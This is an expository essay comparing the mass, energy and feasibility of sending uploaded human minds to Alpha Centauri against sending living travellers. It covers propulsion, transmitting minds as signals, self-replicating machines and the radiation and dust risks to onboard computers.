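Tipler (2024), in *The Ultimate Rocket, the Ultimate Energy Source*, proposes the limiting case, a rocket that expels neutrinos at almost the speed of light. It would need only about 22% more mass at launch than on arrival. However, it relies on turning hydrogen atoms entirely into neutrinos, a process nobody has observed.

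For a given engine and trip, the mass ratio is the same whatever the payload. A payload a thousand times lighter therefore needs a thousandth of the propellant and energy, which is why uploads look attractive. The saving has a limit, because nobody knows how to build a fusion engine that weighs a few kilograms.

### What a living traveller weighs

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists what a spacecraft must have to carry people, including pressure vessels, air and water recycling, food stores, waste handling, exercise and medical equipment, fire protection and a radiation shelter.

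Supplies alone would be heavy on a 44-year trip to Alpha Centauri. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) allows each traveller 0.62 kilograms of dry food, 0.84 of oxygen and 4 of water a day. Without recycling, each person would need 87 tonnes. Recovering 98% of the oxygen and water would reduce this to about 11 tonnes, of which 10 are food. The crew could grow its food, but then the ship would have to carry farms and a power supply to light them.

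In *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), the aerospace engineer Andreas Hein draws on earlier studies to estimate the total at around 100 tonnes per person. Even with regular deliveries from Earth, the International Space Station weighs about 60 tonnes for each member of its usual crew of seven. Hein's figure is a rough allowance, not the weight of a finished design, and a ship that had to last 44 years without deliveries might need considerably more, which would favour uploads.

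Hein cites an estimate that a colony needs at least 20,000 people to be genetically viable. At 100 tonnes per person, the mission would weigh two million tonnes. At a tenth of light speed, its kinetic energy would equal about 8,000 years of the world's electricity at today's rate.

Designers of generation ships, whose passengers live and die on the way, reduce the energy needed by travelling slowly. *World ships* (2020) cites a description of the largest kind as moving at a fraction of a per cent of light speed and taking millennia to arrive. Chrysalis, which won a design competition in 2025, would be 58 kilometres long and carry up to 2,400 people, according to *Discover* magazine. Its designers allow some 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the closest star in the Alpha Centauri system. But Centauri Dreams' *Chrysalis* (2025) points out that nobody has a practical way to propel anything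 that size.

### Ten thousand people in 100 grams

Tipler proposed the most extreme saving in a 1997 paper for a NASA workshop, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Small Town Among the Stars* (2012). The payload would weigh 100 grams and hold the minds of 10,000 people, with each mind taking 10²⁰ bits and each atom storing one bit. The minds would need 10²⁴ atoms in total, and 100 grams of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁴. At a tenth of light speed, the payload's kinetic energy would equal the output of a one-gigawatt power station over about 12 hours.

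But nobody can store data in bulk at one bit per atom, and the 100 grams covers only the memory, not a machine to run the minds. The mass also depends on how much detail a mind requires. *Transcendence Going Interstellar* (Hein, 2014) gives 10²² to 10²⁷ bits to describe a brain down to its molecules. At the lower figure, Tipler's payload would hold 100 people, and at the upper one, a single person would need 100 kilograms.

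Tipler also pointed out that uploads could make the journey feel shorter by running slowly. At a tenth of light speed, relativity shortens the 44-year trip by only about 80 days for those on board. An upload running at a five-hundredth of normal speed would experience the trip as 32 days. For a living crew to experience so short a trip, the ship would have to fly so close to the speed of light that it needed nearly 10,000 times as much energy per kilogram as at a tenth of light speed.

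The slower clock needs no extra propulsion, and it cuts the computer's workload. Friends at home would still be 44 years older when the ship arrived. Because one second of the crew's thought would take more than eight minutes, automatic systems would have to speed the crew up in an emergency.

### Which technology comes first

Wiley (2011), in *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel*, argues from the order in which inventions tend to arrive. If history ran again many times, the printing press would nearly always precede the steam engine, which requires more iron and more knowledge of physics. Wiley thinks uploading and human-level AI will likewise arrive before a crewed starship, so by the time anyone could launch a living crew, it would be much easier to send machines instead. Wiley prefers sending uploads to sending AI because an upload is a person, so sending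 one counts as people going to the stars.

A crew in suspended animation would be a fairer comparison for uploads than a crew that stays awake for 44 years, but neither Wiley nor Hein estimates how much a sleeping crew would weigh. Wiley expects suspended animation to arrive before uploading and acknowledges that sleeping crews would need much less space and possibly fewer supplies. Wiley argues that uploads would still have the advantage, partly because a ship need not carry a robot body for every mind aboard.

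The argument requires only that uploading arrive before starships. That is less certain than AI arriving before them. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 gave a median date of 2125 for human emulation, while the programme that prompted Wiley's and Prisco's articles aimed to make starflight possible by 2111. Nobody has a credible date for a starship either, so uploading might still come first, but Wiley's claim that it is decades ahead is too confident.

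A ship that launches early risks being overtaken by a faster one. At 1% of light speed, a ship would take 437 years to reach Alpha Centauri. One that left 300 years later at 10% would arrive 93 years before it. Wiley imagines living colonists arriving to find an established society of uploads and AI that might not welcome them. Hein describes a related problem, the "waiting paradox", in which there is always a reason to postpone the launch if computers get lighter every year.

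### Uploads on light sails

Prisco proposes a different kind of propulsion for uploaded crews. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that a spacecraft can avoid the limits of the rocket equation if an outside source beams energy to it. Lasers near home would push on a thin reflective sail, so the craft would carry no propellant for the outward trip.

Prisco developed the idea in *We Should Upload Human Minds on Stephen Hawking's Interstellar Mission*, an article about Breakthrough Starshot. This $100 million research programme planned to use 100 gigawatts of lasers to push craft weighing a few grams, including the sail, to a fifth of light speed. Its backers have since discontinued it. Prisco suggested that by the time such probes flew, probably well into the second half of the century, each might carry a computer able to run a mind.

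The force on a perfectly reflective sail is 2P/c, where P is the power of the light and c its speed. For 100 gigawatts that is about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult on Earth. This force would accelerate a three-gram craft at some 23,000 times Earth's gravity, bringing it to a fifth of light speed in under five minutes. No living crew could survive that, so an upload's tolerance of acceleration is an advantage on a sail. It matters much less on a rocket, which could reach a tenth of light speed in 35 days at an acceleration no greater than Earth's gravity.

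Starshot's probes had no way to slow down, so an upload aboard one, travelling at a fifth of light speed, would cover the distance from Earth to the Sun every 42 minutes and pass through the target's planetary system in hours. A few grams is also an extremely tight mass limit for a computer that can run a mind.

### Hein's mass budget

In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) estimated the mass of a probe whose computer matched a human brain. They assumed that this would require 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a figure from the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and that by 2050 a kilogram of computer could do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The computers would then weigh 40 tonnes.

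If the machine drew 100 megawatts, its solar cells would weigh 100 tonnes at one kilowatt per kilogram. Nearly all that power would turn into heat. Unless the probe threw material overboard, it could shed that heat only by radiating it away, which would require another 100 tonnes of radiators. Everything else, assumed to weigh half as much as the computers, would add 20 tonnes.

The total is 260 tonnes, more than twice Hein's allowance for a living traveller. It also exceeds the 200-tonne payload that *Project Icarus* (2016) sets as a goal for a fusion ship that would reach a nearby star and stop there in under a century. On this budget, one upload saves mass only if a living traveller needs more than 260 tonnes. Hein and Baxter expected the two to need equal mass between 2050 and 2060 as computers improved, and suggested that the payload could shrink to about one kilogram by 2090.

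Power is the least certain part of the estimate. Hein and Baxter give a range from 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how far computers improve. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probe would weigh 62 tonnes at the low end and about 200,000 tonnes at the high end.

The 10²⁰ FLOP/s requirement may also be far too high. The mouse-based estimates for simple neuron models range from 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain in real time. If every part of the budget shrinks in proportion, the probe becomes much lighter.

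| | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (Hein and Baxter) | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40 tonnes | 136 kg | 10 kg |
| Solar cells | 100 tonnes | 340 kg | 26 kg |
| Radiators | 100 tonnes | 340 kg | 26 kg |
| Other systems | 20 tonnes | 68 kg | 5 kg |
| Total | 260 tonnes | About 900 kg | About 70 kg |
| Power | 100 megawatts | 340 kilowatts | 26 kilowatts |

On these figures, an upload would be 110 to 1,500 times lighter than a living traveller. The 1,500 figure is too optimistic, because some parts of a probe don't shrink with its computer. Five kilograms would have to include the frame, guidance, dust shield, brakes and a transmitter that can reach Earth. The budget also leaves out the computing needed to simulate a body and its surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over whether an emulation needs a faithful copy of its original body or only a working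 loop between its actions and its senses.

Even 70 kilograms is too much for Starshot's laser. Ignoring the sail's mass, the same 670 newtons would accelerate it at about the strength of Earth's gravity, so reaching a fifth of light speed would take ten weeks. The laser would have to stay focused on the sail until the craft was about 1,300 times as far away as the Sun is from Earth.

### Checking the assumed progress in computers

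Hein and Baxter started from the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum, at 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per kilogram, and assumed a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050. A current rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs roughly 1.5 tonnes, draws about 130 kilowatts and performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That is nearly 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per kilogram, about 150 times MareNostrum's figure. The improvement has been smaller in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic used to rate supercomputers.

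For performance per kilogram to improve another 650-fold by 2050, it would have to double about every two and a half years, which is plausible but far from assured. Performance per watt needs to improve only about 22-fold, which means doubling about every five years. That assumption looks cautious, since Hein cites a historical trend of doubling every 1.57 years.

Memory is a bigger problem, and the budget leaves it out. A human emulation needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill the fast memory of 63 to 125 such racks, which weigh 95 to 190 tonnes. On today's hardware, an upload needs about as much mass as a living traveller before counting solar cells or radiators. Much of a rack's weight is framework and cooling equipment that a spacecraft designer could trim, so the true figure would be lower. But to fit the smallest emulation into the table's 10-kilogram computer, fast memory would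 have to hold about 9,000 times as much per kilogram as it does in these racks.

Hein and Baxter extrapolate their budget from a supercomputer on Earth, though they note that spacecraft processors perform about a hundred times worse per kilogram than those on the ground. If that gap persisted, the 10-kilogram computer would weigh a tonne and the 136-kilogram one nearly 14 tonnes.

### Carrying minds that are switched off

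Starlight between the stars is too faint to power the computers, so Hein and Baxter would switch them off until the probe arrived. Another option is to run them slowly. If power fell in proportion to speed, the two smaller computers in the table would need only 52 and 680 watts at a five-hundredth of normal speed. The nuclear generator on NASA's Curiosity rover weighs 45 kilograms and produced about 110 watts when new, so one to seven of them might keep a single mind running, though their output would fall during the flight. Today's chips draw considerable power even when nearly idle, so this would require new designs.

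Switching off a single mind saves little mass, because the probe must still carry the computer, solar cells and radiators. But keeping additional passengers switched off greatly reduces the mass needed for each one. A probe that can run one mind at a time could carry thousands more in storage, which doesn't need fast memory. Solid-state drives that hold 122 terabytes are already on sale and weigh roughly 200 grams each, so the 11 to 22 needed to store a mind would weigh two to four and a half kilograms. Storing the 20,000 people of Hein's minimum colony would take 44 to 88 tonnes of drives, less than the mass allowed for one living traveller.

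Ordinary drives can lose their data within a few years without power, so the probe would have to refresh them regularly during the journey or use a more durable kind of memory. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), who compared sending data as physical objects with sending it as signals, concluded that duplicate copies and shields against dust and radiation would add negligible weight below a fifth of light speed.

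The stored passengers would still have to share the computers on board. If the probe could run only one mind at a time, 20,000 people taking equal turns over a century would get less than two days each, unless the first to wake could build more computers.

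## Sending minds as signals, and what must be built first

A mind stored as data could be transmitted to another star at the speed of light and run on a computer there. The trip to Alpha Centauri would take 4.4 years, instead of 44 in a ship travelling at a tenth of that speed, and the traveller would experience none of it. But a receiver and a computer would have to be in place first, and the nearest factories are 41 trillion kilometres away.

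### Scheffer's argument

Scheffer (1994), in *Machine Intelligence, the Cost of Interstellar Travel and Fermi Paradox*, assumed that machines can be intelligent and that their computers will resemble today's in some fundamental ways. Today's computers can copy a program exactly and run it on another machine, so such a mind could travel as data. Scheffer concluded that sending it by radio would be many orders of magnitude cheaper than moving matter, including the cost of energy and antennas.

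Scheffer used this to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). If travel by radio is so cheap, a young civilisation has a strong reason to join an existing network instead of settling the galaxy. Each galaxy would then probably have at most one advanced civilisation, perhaps with a single set of goals. That weakens the usual argument that at least one of many independent civilisations would have spread everywhere by now.

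The size of the saving depends on the antennas. *The Andromeda Study* (2017), a design for a tiny probe to Alpha Centauri, puts the minimum radio energy a receiver must collect at 7.66 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit, for a noise temperature of 8 kelvin. The transmitter must send far more, because nearly all the beam misses the receiver.

One of the lowest estimates of the memory a running human emulation needs is about 10¹⁶ bits. Sending that much between two 70-metre dishes, the largest that track spacecraft today, would take about 1/400 of the energy needed to accelerate a 100-tonne living traveller to a tenth of light speed. But Tipler's estimate for a mind is 10²⁰ bits, which would take 25 times as much energy to send as the traveller. Dishes a kilometre wide at both ends would cut the transmission energy by a factor of about 42,000, so radio would take far less energy than the traveller for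 either estimate. Scheffer's conclusion therefore holds if someone has built very large antennas, including one at the destination. The first travellers from Earth would not have one waiting for them, as a newcomer to an existing galactic network would.

### Hein's four mission designs

Hein sketched four ways to found a colony with uploaded minds. All four rely on replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves and other equipment from local materials. The times in the table assume that ships travel at a tenth of light speed and that, in designs B and C, people wait for news that the colony is ready.

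| Design | What leaves first | How the minds travel | Years until the first mind can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One ship | Replicators and stored minds together | In the same ship | 44, plus building time |
| B. Replicators first | Replicators | In a second ship | 92, plus building time |
| C. Receiver | Replicators, which build a receiver | As a signal at light speed | 53, plus building time |
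| D. Wormhole | Replicators, which build a receiver | As data through a shortcut in space | 44, plus building time, if wormholes exist |

Design A is the simplest, but everyone aboard depends on machines untested at the destination. Hein suggests design B for cases where construction takes decades or centuries. The second ship would depart only if the colony worked, and it could use a faster engine, giving equipment less time to fail.

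Design C is no faster than design A for the first arrivals, because the replicators still have to make the slow trip. But people can stay at home until the receiver works, so if the scan destroys the brain, nobody would have to give up a living body for a colony that might fail. Later travellers would also arrive in 4.4 years without another launch.

People could save up to nine years by timing the signal to arrive just as the replicators finished the receiver, but if construction ran late, the signal would be lost, and they could resend it only if they had kept the file. Even with a working receiver, a report of missing data would take 4.4 years to reach Earth and the replacement another 4.4 years to arrive, so the sender would need to keep a copy for at least 8.8 years.

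Design D relies on unknown physics. Hein took the idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who speculated that microscopic wormholes might carry data or tiny probes. Nobody has observed a wormhole or knows how to make one. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) keeps to proven physics, so it leaves wormholes out.

### How long a transmission would take

According to an earlier calculation, "teleporting" a person would take trillions of years. It assumed 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for the brain, the most information physics allows in such an object, and a rate of 3 × 10¹⁹ bits a second. Hein replied that a copy hardly needs quantum detail, and used the molecular estimate of 10²² to 10²⁷ bits instead.

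Hein wrote that sending 10²² to 10²⁷ bits at 3 × 10¹⁹ bits per second would take between an hour and ten years, but the correct range is about six minutes to a year. Although the correct times are shorter, the assumed rate is much too high. Visible light oscillates roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, so a single beam would have to carry about 60,000 bits in every cycle.

Published studies of interstellar links give far lower rates. Parkin (2020), in *A Starshot Communication Downlink*, calculated that a 100-watt laser on a passing sailcraft could send 260 bits a second from Alpha Centauri to a 30-metre telescope, or 1,500 with ideal decoding. Bailer-Jones cites a more optimistic 2016 study, which calculated a rate of 390 million bits a second with a 30-metre transmitter and an array of receivers equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres wide.

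| Size of the file | At 3 × 10¹⁹ bits a second | At 390 million bits a second | At 260 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10¹⁴ bits (synapse strengths only) | 0.02 milliseconds | 21 days | 85,000 years |
| 10¹⁶ bits (smallest running emulation) | 0.3 milliseconds | 10 months | 1.2 million years |
| 10²⁰ bits (Tipler) | 3 seconds | 8,100 years | 12 billion years |
| 10²² bits (Hein, low) | 6 minutes | 810,000 years | 1.2 trillion years |
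| 10²⁷ bits (Hein, high) | 1 year | 81 billion years | 120 quadrillion years |

The smallest estimate of the file size comes from *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, which multiplies 150 trillion synapses by 4.7 bits each. This estimate leaves out which neurons each synapse connects, so a usable file would be larger.

### Power, aperture, distance and noise

A simple equation gives the power that reaches the receiver under ideal conditions, to within a small numerical factor:

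Pᵣ = Pₜ × Aₜ × Aᵣ / (λ² × d²).

Pₜ is the transmitter's power, Aₜ and Aᵣ are the areas of the transmitting and receiving antennas or telescopes, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. The New Horizons probe took 15 months to return 6 gigabytes from Pluto. Proxima Centauri is 8,000 times as far away, so the same equipment would deliver 64 million times less power.

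Shorter wavelengths help because the beam spreads less. Bailer-Jones calculates that a 10-watt radio transmitter with a one-metre dish at Proxima would deliver about one photon every six minutes to a 70-metre dish on Earth. An infrared laser with the same power and aperture would deliver two photons a second to a 10-metre telescope with a fiftieth of the dish's area. Hippke (2017) estimates in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes* that a one-metre laser transmitter at Alpha Centauri could send about one bit a second per watt to a 39-metre telescope.

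Shortening the wavelength keeps raising the data rate down to X-rays. Each photon takes more energy at shorter wavelengths, but the beam narrows fast enough to make up for it. Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, put the physical limit at about one nanometre, because a mirror's surface can't be smoother than the atoms in it. Lasers at that wavelength are about a hundred times short of being cost-efficient, and both stations would have to be in space because air absorbs X-rays.

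One photon can carry more than one bit. In the method Parkin assumes, the sender divides time into blocks of 1,024 slots and flashes the laser in one slot per block. The choice of slot encodes ten bits. Laboratory experiments have reached 14.5 bits per photon.

Noise cancels much of this advantage, because a stray photon looks exactly like a signal photon. In Parkin's design, the worst noise is light from Alpha Centauri A that scatters into the detector. It fades within weeks as the star moves away from the line of sight to the sailcraft, but it wouldn't fade for a colony that stayed near the star. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) assumes one stray photon per time slot, which would make about 11% of the bits wrong. With a fifth of the signal set aside for error correction, a swarm of tiny probes could return 900 bits a second, or 3.4 gigabytes a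 year. A file of 10¹⁶ bits would take about 370,000 years at that rate.

Parkin's link and the swarm's both send data from a weak probe to Earth. A link that carries minds outwards could have its large array and power supply at home, and the equation gives the same result whichever end does the sending. If an array about 10 kilometres wide, the size planned for Breakthrough Starshot's launch laser, sent infrared light to a 30-metre telescope at Alpha Centauri, about 60 kilowatts would deliver 10¹³ photons a second. At one bit per photon, that is about the data rate of a commercial optical fibre. Sunlight in the same range of wavelengths would be roughly a tenth as bright as the signal. Sending 10¹⁶ bits would take 17 minutes, Tipler's 10²⁰ bits about four months, and Hein's upper figure three million years.

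Such a transmitter would be very hard to build because the array has to keep all its light waves in step across the full 10 kilometres, whereas receiving telescopes can pool the photons they catch. The beam would be about 10,000 kilometres wide on arrival, less than the width of the Earth, so the operators would have to predict the receiver's position more than four years ahead. Hippke and Forgan suggest that the first messages to a planet could use a deliberately wide beam, and that each side could then send the other its exact orbit.

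A star can also act as a lens, because its gravity bends passing light to a focus. The Sun's focus begins about 550 times as far from it as the Earth is. According to *Interstellar communication network*, a relay station there could increase data rates about a million-fold, although the link would need a station at each end.

### Carrying the data instead

Before Scheffer's paper, *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1983) argued that spacecraft are better than signals for exploring other stars and contacting anyone who lives there. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) compared signals with probes for sending data, using the term "inscribed matter" for information written into a physical object. A beam spreads out and most of it misses the receiver, whereas a probe arrives whole. The energy a probe needs depends on its speed, not on the distance.

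They assumed a storage density of 10²³ bits per gram. Their example is a molecular tape, a long chain of carbon atoms in which each atom carries one of three possible pairs of side groups. Nobody has built one. DNA stores about 5 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and the solid-state drives now on sale store about 20 billion times less per gram than the tape would. Sending the tape at a tenth of light speed would deliver about 10¹¹ bits per joule, counting the energy needed to accelerate it and to stop it.

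The table compares the energy needed to send one mind to Alpha Centauri. For matter, it includes only the payload's kinetic energy at a tenth of light speed. The radio figures are based on a wavelength of 3.6 centimetres and the theoretical minimum energy per bit. The laser figures are based on one bit per photon.

| Method | 10¹⁶ bits | 10²⁰ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Living traveller, 100 tonnes | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ J | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ J |
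| Today's solid-state drives | 10¹⁵ J (2 kg) | 9 × 10¹⁸ J (20 tonnes) |
| Molecular tape | 4.5 × 10⁴ J | 4.5 × 10⁸ J |
| Radio, 70-metre dishes | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ J | 1.1 × 10²¹ J |
| Radio, 1-kilometre dishes | 2.7 × 10¹² J | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ J |
| Laser, 10-kilometre array to 30-metre telescope | 6 × 10⁷ J | 6 × 10¹¹ J |

The tape's figures are misleading on their own because a milligram of tape can't steer, brake or read itself out, and the ship carrying it would weigh vastly more than the data. If a ship has to go anyway, as in design A, adding thousands of stored minds costs almost nothing. Once a receiver exists, a signal avoids the cost of another ship and arrives in a tenth of the time.

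Hippke and colleagues reach a similar division. To match the probe's energy efficiency over the distance to Alpha Centauri, X-ray telescopes would have to be about a kilometre wide at both ends, and visible-light telescopes about ten times wider. Metre-sized telescopes at the gravitational focus of each star would be more energy-efficient than the probe. They favour probes when the data exceed 10²³ bits and the recipient can wait, and for very long distances. The recipient can also read a probe's data at any time after it arrives, but has to be listening when a signal arrives.

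Stored data should survive the trip. Cosmic rays would knock fewer than 10¹¹ atoms out of place per cubic centimetre each year, so 44 years of exposure would displace less than one atom in 20 billion. Three centimetres of plastic shielding would stop only a tenth of the particles, and Hippke and colleagues conclude that the mass would be better used for error correction.

### Why every design needs replicators

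An uploaded mind needs a computer to run it. A colony of 20,000 uploads, all running at once, would need about 1,400 to 18,000 tonnes of computers, solar cells and radiators, if each mind needs the 70 to 900 kilograms estimated for simple neuron models on 2050 hardware. Carrying that much would remove most of the advantage of sending uploads, so machines would have to make the equipment from asteroids or planets at the destination. Design C also needs a receiver there before anyone can arrive.

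Hein imagines that a small group of uploads would wake first and decide how to proceed, then mine materials and build more computers so that others could wake. They would then make biological bodies, which all four designs require. For an upload to live in such a body, its memories would have to be written into a newly grown brain by setting the strengths of more than 100 trillion synapses in living tissue, which nobody knows how to do. Uploads could use robot bodies instead, and Hein also mentions sending fertilised human eggs alongside the uploads.

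The most detailed estimate of what replicators might weigh is in *Eternity in six hours*, where Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether humanity could send replicators to every galaxy it can still reach. They assumed that people can eventually build anything that nature can, and automate any task that people can do.

Their upper bound for the mass of a replicator is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. Their preferred figure is 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. They reason from living things such as acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram. An acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a huge factory for making more acorns.

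In their plan, a fixed launcher near the Sun, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, accelerates the probe, so it needs to carry fuel only for braking. To power the launches, machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the new power for more digging, they would finish in 31 years. Launching two fusion-braked probes to each of 760 million galaxies at 80% of light speed would then take six hours of the collectors' output. If the probes carried 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take 11,400 years of output.

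A trip to Alpha Centauri at a tenth of light speed is far easier. The table applies their rocket efficiencies to it.

| Replicator | Braking engine | Mass at launch | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | Fusion | 0.1 kg | 12 gigawatt-hours |
| 30 grams | Fission | 0.4 kg | 47 gigawatt-hours |
| 500 tonnes | Fusion | 1,600 tonnes | About 7 years of the world's electricity |
| 500 tonnes | Fission | 6,300 tonnes | About 25 years of the world's electricity |

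They assume that the launcher wastes half its energy, which doubles the last column.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies the most vulnerable parts of their plan. At 80% of light speed, halving the fusion engine's exhaust speed would multiply the launch mass by nearly half a million. At a tenth of light speed, it would only about triple the launch mass, so rocket efficiency is much less of a worry for a nearby target. Shrinking the engine would still be a problem, since a 30-gram replicator would need a working fusion or fission rocket with a total mass of a few hundred grams at most.

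A light sail wouldn't need an engine, but a laser at home can't slow it down at the other end. Bailer-Jones describes magnetic sails that brake against the thin gas between the stars, but they would weigh tonnes and suit only heavy ships. *Interstellar communication network* cites work showing that a very light sail could use starlight and magnetic fields to stop if it arrived at about 1% of light speed, but at that speed the trip would take more than four centuries.

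The replicator is the largest uncertainty, with a factor of 17 million between the two masses. A one-gram acorn can build an oak tree out of its surroundings, but it needs air, water and soil, and the tree contains no computer chips. A replicator on an asteroid would have to refine its own metals and silicon and make processors, which on Earth takes specialised factories and suppliers in many countries. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that roots already extract minerals from all sorts of ground, and that a replicator would also have lasers and detailed knowledge of chemistry. This is a fair argument that small replicators are possible, but it is little help in predicting when anyone could build one. They expect the technology within "the next few millennia", a much looser forecast than any of those for uploading.

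Replicators would also make it cheaper to reach stars beyond the first, though the first would cost as much as before. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes Tipler's argument that a civilisation needs to build only a few replicators, enough for one to copy itself successfully at another star. The copies would then spread through the rest of the galaxy at no further expense to the senders, and Tipler thought they could fill it in 300 million years. Each new system could have a receiver for Scheffer's travellers.

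## The case against sending uploaded minds

An upload has no body to protect, but it depends on a computer that has to work for decades with no engineer within light-years. Prisco wrote that an uploaded crew would not need radiation shielding. This is nearly right about the slow wear that radiation causes in chips, but single particles can also cause errors, and dust is another hazard.

### Dust

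At a tenth of light speed, the thin gas between the stars hits a ship as a beam of fast protons, and each dust grain makes a small crater. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated that dust would wear away at least half a millimetre of the front surface on a trip to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. They suggested a graphite shield one to three millimetres thick. To stop the protons as well, Hippke and colleagues allowed a little over a centimetre at a tenth of light speed. Graphite that thick weighs about 25 kilograms per square metre, so a long, thin probe would need the least shielding. The probe would have to keep its solar panels and radiators folded behind the shield until it arrived. These figures come from simulations, because nobody has fired dust at a target at such speeds.

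Large grains are harder to plan for. Hoang and colleagues found that a single grain about 15 micrometres in radius could vaporise a one-gram craft at a fifth of light speed. By their formula, vaporising a 70-kilogram probe at a tenth of light speed would take a grain about a millimetre in radius, though a much smaller one could ruin the computer if it got through the shield. If one dust model they cite held all the way to Alpha Centauri, grains of five micrometres or more would hit each square metre up to 1,300 times, or once every 12 days, each with about 700 joules, somewhat more than a pistol bullet. They expect the true number to be much lower, because the model describes the dusty plane in which the planets orbit, and Alpha Centauri lies outside it.

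Bailer-Jones accepts that no shield can stop the largest grains and suggests sending a swarm of probes, so that some survive. With uploads aboard, that would mean putting copies of the same people on several ships. If two ships arrived, there would be two copies of each person, and on some theories of identity neither would be the person who left. The crews could agree that a copy wakes only if the ship ahead of it has gone silent, but a ship could also go silent because its transmitter broke.

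### Radiation and old age

Cosmic rays are fast atomic nuclei that arrive from every direction. Stopping nearly all of them would take several metres of material, so a light probe would have to tolerate the dose. Doses are usually measured in rads, and one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

*Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman, 2022) puts the cosmic-ray dose at about 200 rad over 30 years. It also gives a yearly rate of 0.6 rad, but its own calculation comes to about 6. *BLISS* (2023), a design for a swarm of small probes within the solar system, cites measurements of 10 to 20 rad a year. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) allows for a much higher dose, 1,000 to 10,000 rad for a single flight at a fifth of light speed.

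The best radiation test of a modern AI chip comes from Google, which is studying data centres in orbit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one of the company's chips in a proton beam and ran AI programs on it as the dose built up.

| Dose a ship would receive in 44 years | Rad |
|---|---|
| Modelled by Lubin and colleagues | About 280 |
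| From the measurements that *BLISS* cites | 440–880 |

| Dose that chips can take | Rad |
|---|---|
| Google chip: memory starts to misbehave | 2,000 |
| Ordinary commercial chips | About 10,000 |
| Google chip: no permanent failure up to | 15,000 |
| Recent transistors tested separately | About 100,000 |

Chips could survive a 44-year trip unless the highest radiation estimate is right. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed would take 437 years and absorb 2,800 to 8,700 rad, enough to cause problems in its memory chips.

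A single particle can also flip a stored bit or spoil a calculation without doing lasting damage. In a proton beam, Google's chip made about one undetected error for every 17 rad. At 6 to 20 rad a year, that is one error per chip every 10 months to 2.7 years. A human emulation would need at least 4,500 to 9,000 of today's chips to hold its state, so it would make roughly 5 to 30 such errors a day. The true rate could be higher, because cosmic rays also include nuclei heavier than protons.

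Some of these errors would persist. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fed ten pictures to a neural-network chip in a proton beam. At one point, 39 outputs in a row were for a category that none of the ten pictures belonged to, while the chip kept running at its normal speed.

Flipped bits in memory are the easier problem. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) guesses that an interstellar flight would have about 1,000 flipped bits, because the Voyager 2 probe had one and the flight would cover a thousand times the distance. But the number of bits flipped by cosmic rays depends on time and the amount of memory, not on distance. Voyager 2's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory, and its flip came after 33 years. A human emulation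 needs at least 1.3 petabytes, about 19 billion times as much, so at Voyager 2's rate it would have about 1.6 million flips a day.

Error-correcting memory can repair flipped bits. It stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes an eighth more memory and is enough to correct one flip in each group. A program regularly sweeps through the memory to repair flips before a second one lands in the same group. With hourly sweeps, a double flip would get through about once in nine years, and the program could detect it from the check bits and restore the group from a saved copy.

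Errors in calculation need other defences. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rejects radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) instead recommends layers of protection, such as repeating critical calculations, saving the state regularly and checking that outputs make sense. The most thorough version would run the whole emulation on three computers and take the majority answer at each step. An upload that learns needs this more than a stored file does, because its synapses keep changing. Checking it against a backup, as one would a file, could not easily distinguish an error from a new memory.

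Tripling the computers, solar cells and radiators and adding a square metre of dust shield would increase the mass of the 70-kilogram probe in the earlier mass budget to about 220 kilograms, and that of the 900-kilogram probe to about 2.5 tonnes. Both are still far below the 100 tonnes Hein allows for a living traveller.

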